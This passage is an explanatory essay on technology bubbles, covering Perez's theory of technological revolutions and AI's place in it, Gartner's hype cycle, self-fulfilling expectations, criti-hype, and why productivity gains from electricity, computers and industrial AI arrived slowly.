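The argument for productive bubbles also depends on how long the assets last. A railway cutting or a buried fibre can remain usable for decades while demand catches up, but computer chips, including those in AI data centres, become outdated much faster. Even a durable asset can lose its value quickly. Odlyzko noted that companies were buying capacity on undersea cables under 25-year contracts. If traffic doubles every year, a link that is the right size today will be far too small in three years, so he advised buyers to spread the cost over about three years instead of 25. Canals were also durable, but they lost much of their traffic to railways.

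A bubble was productive only if its benefits exceeded the money spent, including on duplicate lines, plus the harm from the crash. The benefits must also be larger than those of a slower, less wasteful programme. The length of the railway network, the survival of the fibre and people's continued use of what a bubble paid for are not enough to show that it met these conditions.

### Long-run returns on technology shares

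Technology investors as a group have done better than these two booms might suggest. The *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, from the bank UBS, found that American technology shares had returned 14.1 per cent a year over 29 years, against 10.0 per cent for the whole American market, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn’t equate with bubbles* (2026). At those rates, $1 becomes about $46 in technology shares and $16 in the market. Even someone who bought technology shares in March 2000 and kept them would have been ahead of the market by the end of 2025.

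The wait would have been long, since the Nasdaq did not regain its inflation-adjusted peak until January 2018. The figures also cover a whole sector, including successful companies that joined the stock market after the crash. Someone who had put everything into eToys would have lost it all. And the period ends during another boom in technology shares, so a large fall would reduce the long-run return.

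Railroads made up 63 per cent of the value of the American stock market in 1900 and make up about 1 per cent today. Yet railroad shares have returned more since 1900 than the market as a whole, and more than the shares of newer competitors. An industry can lose most of its importance and still reward shareholders if its profits turn out better than the share price implied when they bought. The Yearbook advises against avoiding either new or old industries, because investors can be too pessimistic about a declining industry as well as too hopeful about a new one.

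## Do new technologies pass through predictable stages?

Some technologies go through a boom, a disappointment and a recovery. Others skip a stage or never recover, and it is usually hard to tell which stage a technology has reached until the later ones arrive. Two theories of such stages have been especially influential. The economist Carlota Perez describes waves of change that transform whole economies over about half a century, while Gartner's hype cycle describes expectations about a single technology. Some sociologists instead study how promises about a technology affect what happens to it.

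### Perez's five revolutions

Perez set out her theory in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She defines a technological revolution as a group of connected technologies that can change the whole economy. It usually includes a cheap new input, such as oil or microchips, and a new infrastructure, such as railways. She counts five since 1771. The starting events below come from Ben Thompson's 2021 article on the book in his newsletter Stratechery.

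| Revolution | Starting event | Golden age | Years until the next start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771, Arkwright's mill opens in Cromford, England | Great British leap | 58 |
| Steam and railways | 1829, trial of the *Rocket* steam engine | Victorian boom | 46 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875, Carnegie's steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the US | 33 |
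| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908, first Ford Model T | Boom after the Second World War | 63 |
| Information and telecommunications | 1971, Intel announces its microprocessor | None yet, according to Perez | Unknown |

Each revolution has two halves of roughly thirty years. In the installation period, investors pay for experiments and new infrastructure while older industries decline. In the deployment period, the technology becomes the normal way to do business and its benefits spread. The two halves are separated by a crash and a recession, which Perez calls the turning point.

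Her explanation begins with the end of the previous revolution. Its markets are nearly full and its technologies have little room to improve, so companies and investors have plenty of money and few profitable uses for it. Some of them back people who are trying something new. Early successes attract more money, and eventually a frenzy develops in which investors fund increasingly far-fetched ideas. Their money pays for much of the infrastructure the new technology needs, as it did in the railway and dot-com booms.

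Perez gives two reasons why a frenzy cannot last. Share prices move far from the value of the businesses. The boom also concentrates income among the rich, which provides money for investment but leaves too few customers for what the new industries could produce. For example, a car factory that needs a million buyers to keep its costs down will struggle if only a hundred thousand households can afford a car.

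After the crash, investors become more cautious and an angry public pushes governments to change the rules. Established companies that invest to expand production take over from speculators. Perez's main example is the period after 1945, when governments encouraged suburban housing and built welfare states, so that workers could afford houses, cars and electrical appliances. Growth continues until markets are saturated again and investors start looking for something new to fund.

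In this theory, a crash is a normal event in the middle of a technology's life. That was useful to point out in 2002, when many people had written off the internet. By 2021 more than four billion people had access to it, so Perez was right that it would keep spreading. She was less accurate about when the golden age would come.

### Where the digital revolution stands

If installation takes about thirty years, the digital revolution that began in 1971 should have reached its turning point around 2001. The introduction to the 2002 book put the turning point at the dot-com crash, according to Stratechery, and a golden age should have followed. But in 2019 Perez compared the present to the 1930s and wrote that there had been two frenzies and no golden age. The first frenzy ended in the dot-com crash and the second in the 2008 financial crisis. She now counts both as part of one long turning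 point, and has said another crash may come.

People who use the theory have expected the golden age several times. The *strategy+business* article *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age* suggested that the economic troubles that began in 2007 "may be about to end", provided the world's leaders acted together. In 2021 Perez published an article titled *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead*. Three years later she wrote that digital technology had brought the world to the threshold of a golden age but that the politics were not ready.

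Perez published an essay in 2022 on why installation had lasted so long. According to her summary in *Articles and Blogs*, a list on her website, there are six reasons, three in the nature of digital technology and three in its circumstances. The most important are the rise of China and a global financial system that has become detached from the rest of the economy. Either could plausibly cause a delay, but she offered the explanation after the delay had happened, and it does not imply a date by which the delay should end.

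Thompson thinks the golden age has already happened, between the dot-com crash and about 2020, as billions of people came online and large, established companies such as Apple and Amazon earned some of the best returns. New products were reaching almost everyone within a few years, and big technology companies had more cash than obvious places to invest it, which is how Perez describes the last phase of a revolution. Thompson and Perez therefore differed by a whole phase about 2021. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) notes that Thompson admires Perez's work but disagrees with her about the move to deployment.

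### AI as the fifth revolution or the sixth

Perez (2024), in *What Is AI’s Place in History?*, argues that AI is a major development within the digital revolution, not the start of a new revolution. She compares it to plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production. Synthetic materials entered almost every industry, replaced natural ones and made many skills obsolete, but they depended on the oil industry and mass consumption. Electricity depended on cheap steel for its equipment and long-distance cables. AI depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors. Perez also allows that AI could help start a sixth revolution, perhaps together with biotechnology and new materials, much as the computers of the 1950s and 1960s came before the digital revolution.

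The opposite view is that AI is the sixth revolution. Battelle sets out the reasoning in *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?*, although he sides with Perez. The internet revolution looks finished because a handful of internet companies dominate the stock market, culture and politics. If it is, AI must be the beginning of the next one. Battelle adds that technology executives benefit from this view because it helps them argue for favourable policies. Their arguments therefore deserve close examination, though they could still be right.

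The two views lead to very different forecasts. The table uses 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as the start of a possible sixth revolution, and applies Perez's usual thirty years to each half.

| | AI belongs to the digital revolution | AI begins a sixth revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the revolution | 1971 | 2022 |
| Stage in 2026 | Turning point, or early deployment | Early installation |
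| Main crash | Past, or soon | Around 2050 |
| Widespread benefits | Possible within years, if governments act | Mostly after 2050 |
| Role for government | Direct investment and write new rules | Let investors experiment |

A crash in AI shares in the next few years would be consistent with both views. It could end the last frenzy of a long turning point, as the first view would have it, or a small early bubble like several in the thirty years between Intel's microprocessor and the dot-com crash. Widespread gains in the early 2030s would be more informative because the second view implies that they should take much longer, although someone defending that view could reply that AI spreads faster than steel did.

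Perez's main argument, that AI depends on earlier digital technology, is weaker than it looks because every revolution on her list depends on earlier ones. Microprocessors need electricity, yet she does not count the digital revolution as a late part of the age of steel and electricity. A better test, taken from her own definition, is whether AI has brought its own cheap input, its own infrastructure and a family of new industries. People could reasonably disagree about all three. For example, a data centre full of AI chips could be seen as a new kind of infrastructure or as a larger version of an old one.

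The label also does not settle whether AI is a lasting technological shift. Plastics and electricity were both lasting shifts, and Perez expects AI to transform or eliminate many industries. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition of a general purpose technology does not require it to begin a new era, and they named the electric motor as a likely general purpose technology.

### How much five cases can show

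Perez's theory rests on five revolutions, of which only four are complete. She told strategy+business that each lasted 45 to 60 years, but the gaps between their starting dates range from 33 to 63. The average is 50, which would put the start of a sixth revolution in 2021. With only four gaps, however, the average is a poor guide. Suppose the gaps vary around a stable average in the usual bell-shaped pattern. The range that should contain the next start 95 per cent of the time is then

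50 ± 3.18 × 13.4 × √(1 + 1/4) ≈ 50 ± 48 years

where 13.4 is the standard deviation of the gaps and 3.18 is the multiplier that statisticians use for a sample of four. The sixth revolution could therefore begin at any time between 1973 and 2069.

Historians also choose the starting dates afterwards. Perez dates mass production from 1908 in her book and from 1913, the year of Ford's assembly line, in her 2024 article. Five years make little difference, but other choices could shift the dates much further. A historian could reasonably start the digital revolution with the invention of the transistor in 1947 instead of Intel's new chip in 1971, which would move every forecast counted from that start 24 years earlier. In 1971 hardly anyone could have known that the chip would mark the start of an era.

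The turning point is the most flexible part of the theory. It lasted until about 1945 in the United States after the crash of 1929, and it has lasted a quarter of a century since the dot-com crash. If a turning point can be any length and include any number of crashes, a long wait for the golden age cannot count against the theory. Countries can also be at different stages. In her book, Perez suggests that Germany's war economy after 1933 was a kind of deployment phase, and that the shape of deployment depends on political choices. This is a sensible view of history, but it means that the theory describes possible outcomes without predicting which will occur.

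Choosing only revolutions that succeeded also creates survivorship bias. In 2021, Thompson's candidate for the next revolution was crypto, meaning digital currencies and related technology. He expected a spectacular bubble and many scams, and pointed out that a new revolution should have both, but we should expect the same of a technology that attracts a bubble and never becomes important. Placing a technology in Perez's installation period assumes that deployment will follow, which is what people are trying to find out during a boom.

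### How Gartner draws its curve

The hype cycle covers single technologies and much shorter periods. According to Gartner (2025), a well-publicised innovation sets off unrealistic expectations, and interest drops when the technology "inevitably" fails to meet them. More realistic and gradual work then leads to a proper understanding of how to use the technology. Gartner calls these stages the technology trigger, the peak of inflated expectations, the trough of disillusionment, the slope of enlightenment and the plateau of productivity. It places dozens of technologies along the curve each year.

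The idea came from Howard Fosdick, who published a "hype curve" in a small computing magazine in 1992. Fosdick had noticed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before it is useful to a company's computer department. To help these departments choose technologies, he advised them to look for early users who could say that a technology had worked for them. Gartner's Jackie Fenn adapted the graph in 1995. In RexxInfo's *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, Fosdick writes that Gartner often failed to credit him.

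Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, thinks Gartner lost the best part of Fosdick's idea. Fosdick showed publicity and practical usefulness separately, whereas Gartner draws a single line. That line mostly follows publicity in its first half and seems to follow successful use after the trough. A technology that loses its publicity and never becomes useful has no place on the second half of the curve. Gartner has since added a label for technologies that become "obsolete before plateau", which is more realistic but weakens the prediction, because being in the trough then doesn't show whether a technology will recover or disappear.

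Gartner uses share prices, media coverage and questions from its clients to place a technology on the hype cycle, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. Analysts can track all three at the time, but can't use any of them to identify a peak before expectations fall. If newspapers printed 1,500 articles about a technology two months ago and 1,000 last month, the trough may have begun, or coverage may have dipped temporarily before rising to 5,000.

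The same article puts the length of a cycle at 10 to 30 years. Software for managing customer relationships took about 20. This range is wide enough to change what a company is worth. Suppose a technology is five years into its cycle and will earn its owner $100 when the cycle ends. To an investor who requires a return of 10 per cent a year, that $100 is worth about $62 today if it arrives in 5 years and about $9 if it arrives in 25. Gartner (2003) assesses time to maturity separately from a technology's position on the curve, so the position was not meant to show how many years remain.

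### What happened to the technologies on the charts

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts. The first, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which became so common that people stopped noticing it, and "emergent computing", which most people have never heard of. It also showed speech recognition as nearly mature, though the technology took decades more to get there. Some technologies skipped stages. Gerard found that smartphones first appeared on the charts in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, without having been at the peak.

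Mullany came to believe that the typical technology does not follow the hype cycle. He argues that people think it does because of survivorship bias and because they remember their past predictions as better than they were.

In August 2024 The Economist extended his work with more of Gartner's data. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and disappointment to widespread use. Many others come into wide use without going through that cycle. Six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

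If these estimates refer to the same set of technologies, the fifth that complete the cycle are the same technologies as the four in ten that recover after falling into the trough, so about half of all technologies fall into it (0.2/0.4 = 0.5). Out of 100 technologies, 20 would fall in and recover, 30 would fall in and stay there, and 50 would never fall in. Supporters of a disappointing technology sometimes cite the curve as a reason to expect a recovery, as Gerard says blockchain enthusiasts do, but on these figures most technologies that fall into the trough do not recover.

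The estimates depend on judgement about what counts as excitement or widespread use, and on which technologies Gartner chooses. Gartner says it picks the technologies on its main chart from about 2,000 that it profiles each year. The ones it picks have presumably already attracted attention, so the true share of inventions that pass through every stage could be even lower.

Academic studies have reached similar conclusions with smaller samples. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's energy and utility charts from 2003 to 2009. They then compared three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a way of turning coal into gas before burning it) with the number of news articles and online searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and proposed adding a mathematical model to make its analyses quantitative. Three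 technologies are a small test, and counts of articles and searches measure attention better than hope, since an accident at a power station would raise both counts.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for evidence of the cycle and found inconsistencies. They suggest keeping the ideas of peak, disappointment and recovery, but as patterns that may or may not appear in a technology's life. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, found that the shape of the hype differed a great deal among internet phone calls, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors.

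Different groups can also be at different stages at the same time. In 2025 The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* reported John Lovelock of Gartner as saying that many company bosses were sliding into the trough over generative AI, which produces text and images. Yet Altman had recently said that about 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, twice as many as in February, and the largest technology companies were spending more than ever on data centres. A single point on a curve cannot represent disappointed managers, a growing number of users and increasingly confident investors. Six in ten is also not a good estimate of the chance that generative AI would fail to recover, because few technologies can have had hundreds of millions of users when they entered the trough.

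Even so, the curve is a useful warning against two common mistakes. Companies that buy a technology because everyone is talking about it often buy too early, and those that reject it after the first disappointments may miss something valuable. In both cases, Fosdick's question about whether the technology has worked for anyone yet is more helpful than the curve, and people can ask it at any stage.

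### Promises that change the outcome

Both stage theories treat expectations mainly as a reaction to a technology. Sociologists of expectations also study how expectations shape the technology. Van Lente and colleagues describe the "performative force" of expectations, meaning that promising something can help bring it about.

The process usually begins with a broad promise, such as curing inherited diseases by replacing faulty genes. Funders who find the promise attractive pay for research. The researchers have to show progress, so they turn the promise into specific targets. Other laboratories adopt similar targets to avoid falling behind, students choose the field because it has jobs, and suppliers develop the equipment it needs. By then, many people are obliged to deliver on the original promise.

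In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling. This forecast became known as Moore's law. Chipmakers came to treat steady doubling as a target and drew up joint plans to meet it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the progress Moore predicted would have happened without his forecast.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's work on financing risk showed how each investor's money can make another's project safer. The same can happen when companies have to build different parts of a technology. Suppose ten companies could each spend $100 million on it, and it will work only if at least eight of them do. If it works, everyone who invested gets $150 million back. A company should invest if p, the chance that at least seven of the others will, satisfies

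150p > 100

which means that p has to be more than two thirds. If all ten believe the chance is 90 per cent, they all invest and the technology works. If they all believe it is 50 per cent, none of them invests and it fails. The optimists and the pessimists would both see events confirm their beliefs, even though the technology is the same.

This makes hype harder to judge. Under the definition used so far, a promise is hype if it goes beyond the evidence at the time, but the promise may itself lead to better evidence later. For the same reason, excitement, investment and the number of people working in a field are not independent signs that a technology will succeed. If a bold forecast attracted the money and the money attracted the engineers, all three signs largely reflect the forecast.

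However, promises can change only how hard people try, not what is physically possible. The superconductors that caused great excitement in 1986 still work only when they are far colder than a household freezer, despite hopes of using them in everyday wiring. A promise is most likely to fulfil itself when the main obstacle is coordination, as in the example of the ten companies.

Disappointment can be self-fulfilling as well. If funders leave after one failure, researchers may never find out whether the next attempt would have worked. In the three cases van Lente and colleagues studied, how well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels affected one another. For example, funders who lose faith in a particular gene therapy may still believe in gene therapy as a whole and pay for another trial.

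### Criti-hype

Critics can spread hype too. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, called this "criti-hype". In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), he welcomes the growing number of books and articles about the problems of technology, but objects to critics who accept what promoters say a technology can do and simply describe the result as a disaster.

Suppose a software company announces that its product will do the work of half the country's accountants. A critic responds with an article about mass unemployment among accountants, which gives the company more publicity. If the critic relied on the announcement, the company is still the only source for the claim, and nobody has tested whether the software can prepare a tax return. A reader may still take their agreement about the product's abilities as good evidence, because the two disagree about whether to welcome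 it.

Journalists at Vice applied the idea of criti-hype to predictions that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and suggested that such warnings can help people who are selling something. Some may, but a warning can be useful to a company and also true, so calling it criti-hype does not refute it. However alarming a warning is, it isn't hype if the critic has good evidence that does not come from the promoters, such as independent tests of what the technology can do. Critics who dismiss a technology without testing it also lack evidence.

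Vinsel also objects to what critics choose to study. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, which summarises an essay he wrote in 2024, many researchers concerned about technology's harms prefer to study the latest hyped inventions, even when hardly anyone uses them yet, and give less attention to older technologies that are hurting people now. A researcher who spends three years on a product that never spreads could have spent them on one that millions of people already use. But researchers who wait until an invention is common may find that companies and customers already depend on it.

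## Why can a real shift be missing from productivity figures for decades?

A new technology can spread for decades before productivity figures improve, because companies usually have to redesign their work to gain much from it. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity growth did not speed up until about 1920. An economist who judged electricity by the figures for 1910 would have called it a disappointment. A technology that never became important could have produced the same figures.

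### Electricity in American factories

The economic historian Paul David made this case famous in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), which compared the slow productivity gains from computers with those from electricity. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) had already described how the factories changed. The productivity figures in the table are Devine's. The electric share is the motor horsepower in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* divided by Devine's total for all factory machinery.

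| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919 the electric share of factory power rose by 48 percentage points, yet output per hour grew by only 1.2 per cent a year, slightly slower than in the 1890s. In the 1920s the share rose by about half as much, but output per hour grew by 5.6 per cent a year. A change in how manufacturers used motors helps explain this difference, which the number of motors alone can't explain.

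In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. The whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop work in an entire room. Turning the shafts used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

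The first manufacturers to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, one motor drove more than a thousand looms. During the 1890s, some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. A few manufacturers eliminated the shafts by putting a motor on every machine, but this arrangement became common only in the 1920s.

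Electric motors saved energy but little money. According to Devine, a factory that changed to group motors typically used 20 to 25 per cent less coal, but fuel made up at most about 3 per cent of the cost of its products, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of total cost. The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. Once each machine had its own motor, managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer had to travel back and forth. Roofs didn't have to support heavy shafts, so buildings could be lighter, and overhead cranes could move freely. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that output often rose by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

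### Why factories waited

Most manufacturers took another twenty years to make the change, despite the large gains. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay largely to the old factories, which still worked. Replacing them was not worth the cost, even though nobody building a new factory would have chosen the same design.

Suppose an old steam factory spends $6 on wages and $3 on materials and fuel to make a chair. A new electric factory would spend only $4 on wages and the same $3 on materials and power, but its owner would also have to recover $3 a chair for the building and machines. Each chair would therefore cost $10 in the new electric factory, compared with $12 in a newly built steam factory. But the old steam factory stays open because its owner has already paid for it and can keep making chairs for $9 each.

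If wages then rise by 60 per cent, the old factory's cost goes up to $12.60 a chair and the new one's to $12.40, so rebuilding becomes worthwhile. Something like this happened in the United States. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, than they had been ten years before. Electricity from the new regional power companies had also become much cheaper, and money for new factories was plentiful.

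David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already had an outstanding decade. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling since 1879, rose by half.

Electricity's share of this acceleration is less certain. David linked about half of it to the growth in electric motor capacity, but that is a statistical association. At the same time, Ford was openly teaching other manufacturers about its assembly line, and expensive labour gave employers a reason to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer. David and Wright think the surge needed both the new factories and the changes in the labour market. If they are right, it might have come even later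 had immigration continued.

### Steam's small early contribution

Steam took even longer to affect productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that it added little to British growth before 1830, and that its largest effect came about a hundred years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Early engines burned a lot of coal, and many factories already had water wheels that worked well. Steam power became much more useful after 1850, when high-pressure engines spread.

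A real shift can also show up in one productivity measure but not in another. Most of the growth in US output per hour between the 1830s and the 1880s came from giving each worker more equipment, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Total factor productivity grew slowly by later standards, although few people would say technology changed slowly in that half-century.

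### Computers and the Solow paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox or the productivity paradox.

Productivity growth slowed further after he wrote it. American labour productivity had grown by about 3.1 per cent a year from 1950 to 1972 and by 1.3 per cent from 1972 to 1988. From 1988 to 1996, as personal computers filled offices, it grew by only 0.8 per cent a year, and total factor productivity grew by 0.1 per cent.

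American labour productivity growth then revived to about 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, close to the rate of the 1950s and 1960s, before slowing again to about 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2016. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a presentation to an Australian workshop, reports that growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia it fell from 2.2 to 1.2 per cent a year.

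An observer relying on productivity figures would have judged computers a failure in 1990, a great success in 2003 and a disappointment in 2015. The slowdown that puzzled Solow began in the early 1970s, before most offices had computers, so computers can't have started it, but it is puzzling that they did so little to offset it.

A simple explanation is that there were not yet enough of them. Economists estimate how much a type of capital adds to growth by multiplying its share of national income by its own growth rate. David cites figures from the economist Daniel Sichel for 1987 to 1993, when computer hardware earned about 0.9 per cent of national income and grew by 17 per cent a year, while software earned 0.7 per cent and grew by 15 per cent. Together they added

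0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 ≈ 0.26 percentage points a year

to growth in output. Even very fast growth in a small part of the capital stock makes little difference to the total. With the same growth rates and five times the share of income, hardware and software would have added about 1.3 points.

David accepts that computers added little because the stock of them was small, but he thinks this doesn't explain why total factor productivity growth fell from about 1.4 per cent a year between 1929 and 1966 to almost nothing between 1966 and 1989. He argues that a general purpose technology needs many other changes before it raises productivity much, including new skills, new ways of organising companies, new laws and further inventions. A shop that buys a computer to print its old order forms faster is much like a mill that used a motor to turn its old shafts.

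Such changes usually take decades, and David points out that companies also waste effort on "blind alleys", ways of using the technology that they later abandon. He considered himself a cautious optimist about computers, but did not think success was guaranteed and thought it foolish for governments simply to wait for it.

Others blamed the statistics. If people replace a paper map with a free one on their phones, recorded output falls even though they have a better map. But Syverson found in 2017 that such unrecorded benefits, though important, were probably too small to explain the productivity slowdown after 2004.

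### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) propose in *The Productivity J-Curve* that reorganising causes a different measurement error. A company adopting a general purpose technology has to make a large intangible investment, meaning spending on things without physical form that pay off later, such as training and new procedures. Statisticians record the wages of the people who do this work but often miss what they produce.

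Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make $10 million of goods a year. It installs a new system, and ten workers spend a year learning to use it and redesigning the firm's procedures. Sales fall to $9 million. The next year, all 100 are making goods again, and sales reach $10.8 million.

| | Before | During the change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $10.8 million |
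| Unrecorded training and redesign | None | $1.0 million | None |
| Part of sales due to that training and redesign | None | None | $0.3 million |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 108 |
| Actual productivity | 100 | 100 | 105 |

During the change, measured productivity falls by 10 per cent because the same number of people are selling fewer goods. But they have also produced $1 million of training and redesign, so actual productivity has not changed. Afterwards, the firm appears to be 8 per cent more productive, but 3 points of that, or $300,000 a year, are the return on the earlier investment. (If the benefits last four years, that is a return of about 8 per cent a year on the $1 million.) Measured productivity dips below the true level and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

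The same happens to a whole economy when many firms reorganise at once. In a simplified form of the equation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive, the error in total factor productivity growth is

measured growth − actual growth = s(k − i)

Here s is unrecorded investment as a share of recorded output, i is the growth rate of that investment, and k is the growth rate of the stock of intangible capital that the investment has built up. Early on, investment grows faster than the stock. If s is 3 per cent, i is 30 per cent and k is 10 per cent, measured growth is 0.6 percentage points too low. Later, investment levels off while the stock keeps growing. If s is 4 per cent, i is 2 per cent and k is still 10 per cent, measured growth is 0.3 percentage points too high.

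Measured productivity growth is too low only while unrecorded investment grows faster than the stock of capital it builds. When the two grow at the same rate, the error disappears, however large the unrecorded investment is. The J-curve therefore can't explain weak growth indefinitely.

Nobody can observe this investment directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it from share prices. If companies with an extra $1 of computer equipment are worth an extra $5 on the stock market, the other $4 may be the value of the software, training and reorganised work that go with the equipment. An earlier study found that each extra dollar of computer equipment was associated with about $12 of extra market value, though the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from $4 to $20.

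After this adjustment for computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put American total factor productivity 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over that period. Labour productivity growth had slowed by about 1.5 points, so the adjustment leaves most of the slowdown unexplained.

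The method also assumes that share prices are right. In a bubble, the market would value companies that own a lot of the new equipment at far more than the equipment cost, and the calculation would count the excess as valuable training and reorganisation. The method is reasonable for studying several decades of data, but it cannot show whether a current boom is a bubble, because it assumes from the start that there is no bubble.

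### AI in American manufacturing, 2012–2021

A more direct test is to follow companies as they adopt a new technology. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with US Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturers. The data mostly come from before ChatGPT and cover uses such as cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will fail. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), a related paper by McElheran and the same colleagues, reports that 22.8 per cent of plants used any AI in 2021, and most of those used it lightly.

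McElheran and colleagues estimated the early effect in three ways, each for an increase of one standard deviation in a plant's or firm's use of AI.

| Method | Difference in total factor productivity |
|---|---|
| Compare plants in 2021, allowing for size, age, equipment and management | 1.3% lower |
| Compare the same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower |
| Compare plants whose use of AI depended on having staff with the right skills | About 44% lower |

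The last method tries to correct for the fact that companies choose whether to adopt AI, and those expecting the largest gains may adopt it first. It uses plant managers' reports of whether a lack of AI skills was holding them back. Plants without that problem used more AI, and the method assumes that AI skills affected productivity only through AI use. The result applies to the roughly 3 per cent of plants that used a lot of AI only because they had the skills, and McElheran and colleagues do not treat it as typical. The estimated loss is more than twenty times as large as in the other estimates, so the evidence that an early loss occurred is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

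These losses seem to have been mostly real, unlike those in the example of the firm that trained its staff. Unfinished goods piled up between stages of production, and plants bought more robots and cut jobs. Plants at least 25 years old did worst, partly because they abandoned management practices that had worked, such as going over performance figures with the staff. Abandoning those practices accounts for about half of their loss, and it was not an investment that statisticians failed to count.

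Firms that were using AI by 2017 and were still in business in 2021 had grown faster than other firms in sales, employment and labour productivity. This fits the second half of a J-curve, but the comparison leaves out firms that closed, which may exaggerate the gain. The data also omit the year each firm adopted AI, so they can't show how long the initial losses lasted. Nor does the comparison show whether AI has since raised productivity across the economy.

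### A slow start or a failure

A lack of productivity gains is only weak evidence against a technology during the years when most successful technologies would show none either. Suppose 80 per cent of technologies that eventually transform an economy have no visible effect on national productivity in their first twenty years, and that failures never have one. If success and failure seemed equally likely at the start, twenty years without a visible effect would lower the chance of success only from 50 to 44 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the successes still had no visible effect after sixty years, sixty years without one would lower it to 9 per cent.

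Nobody knows the real percentages, and electricity and steam are a poor guide to them because both succeeded. A fair estimate would also have to count the technologies that companies spent years reorganising around and then abandoned. As with Perez's revolutions, the length of the wait depends on the starting date chosen. The productivity revival of 1995 came about 45 years after the first commercial computers but only 24 years after Intel's microprocessor. Supporters of a disappointing technology can nearly always find a precedent for waiting longer.

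The economist Robert Gordon thinks computers have already produced their main surge in productivity growth. On his account, they replaced a great deal of repetitive clerical work in the 1970s and 1980s, and the internet brought a further gain that was largely over by 2004. Later inventions such as smartphones mostly improved entertainment and communication. Electric light, cars and indoor plumbing changed far more of daily life, and they could do so only once. If he is right, there was no delayed surge to wait for after 2004, though comparisons with the electric motor encouraged people to expect one.

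This reading has the advantage of accepting the figures as they are, and the J-curve adjustment is too small to refute it. It is weaker as a forecast, because the figures for 1990 would have supported a similar conclusion, and growth revived five years later. Gordon could reply that the revival lasted only nine years.

But productivity growth can slow even after a technology has succeeded. By Devine's figures, output per hour in American factories grew by 2.0 per cent a year from 1929 to 1937 and 1.6 per cent from 1937 to 1948, far below the rate of the 1920s. The Depression and the war make those years hard to interpret, but factories did not go back to steam, and output per hour stayed above its 1929 level. Reorganising a factory raises its productivity once, so growth slows when most factories have reorganised. Gordon's account is therefore compatible with computers having brought a lasting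 shift. He disputes how large it was and whether much more was to come.

Individual companies can provide evidence long before national figures do. If 5 per cent of factories reorganise over ten years and each raises its output per hour by 25 per cent, average productivity growth increases by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, too little to notice. If half of them reorganise, it increases by about 1.2 points. Crocker's reports of gains of 20 to 30 per cent appeared almost two decades before the surge. But they came from manufacturers who were pleased with their new motors, and engineers with electrical equipment to sell were making similar claims. Reports from all the manufacturers who had tried the motors, including those who regretted it, would have been better evidence.

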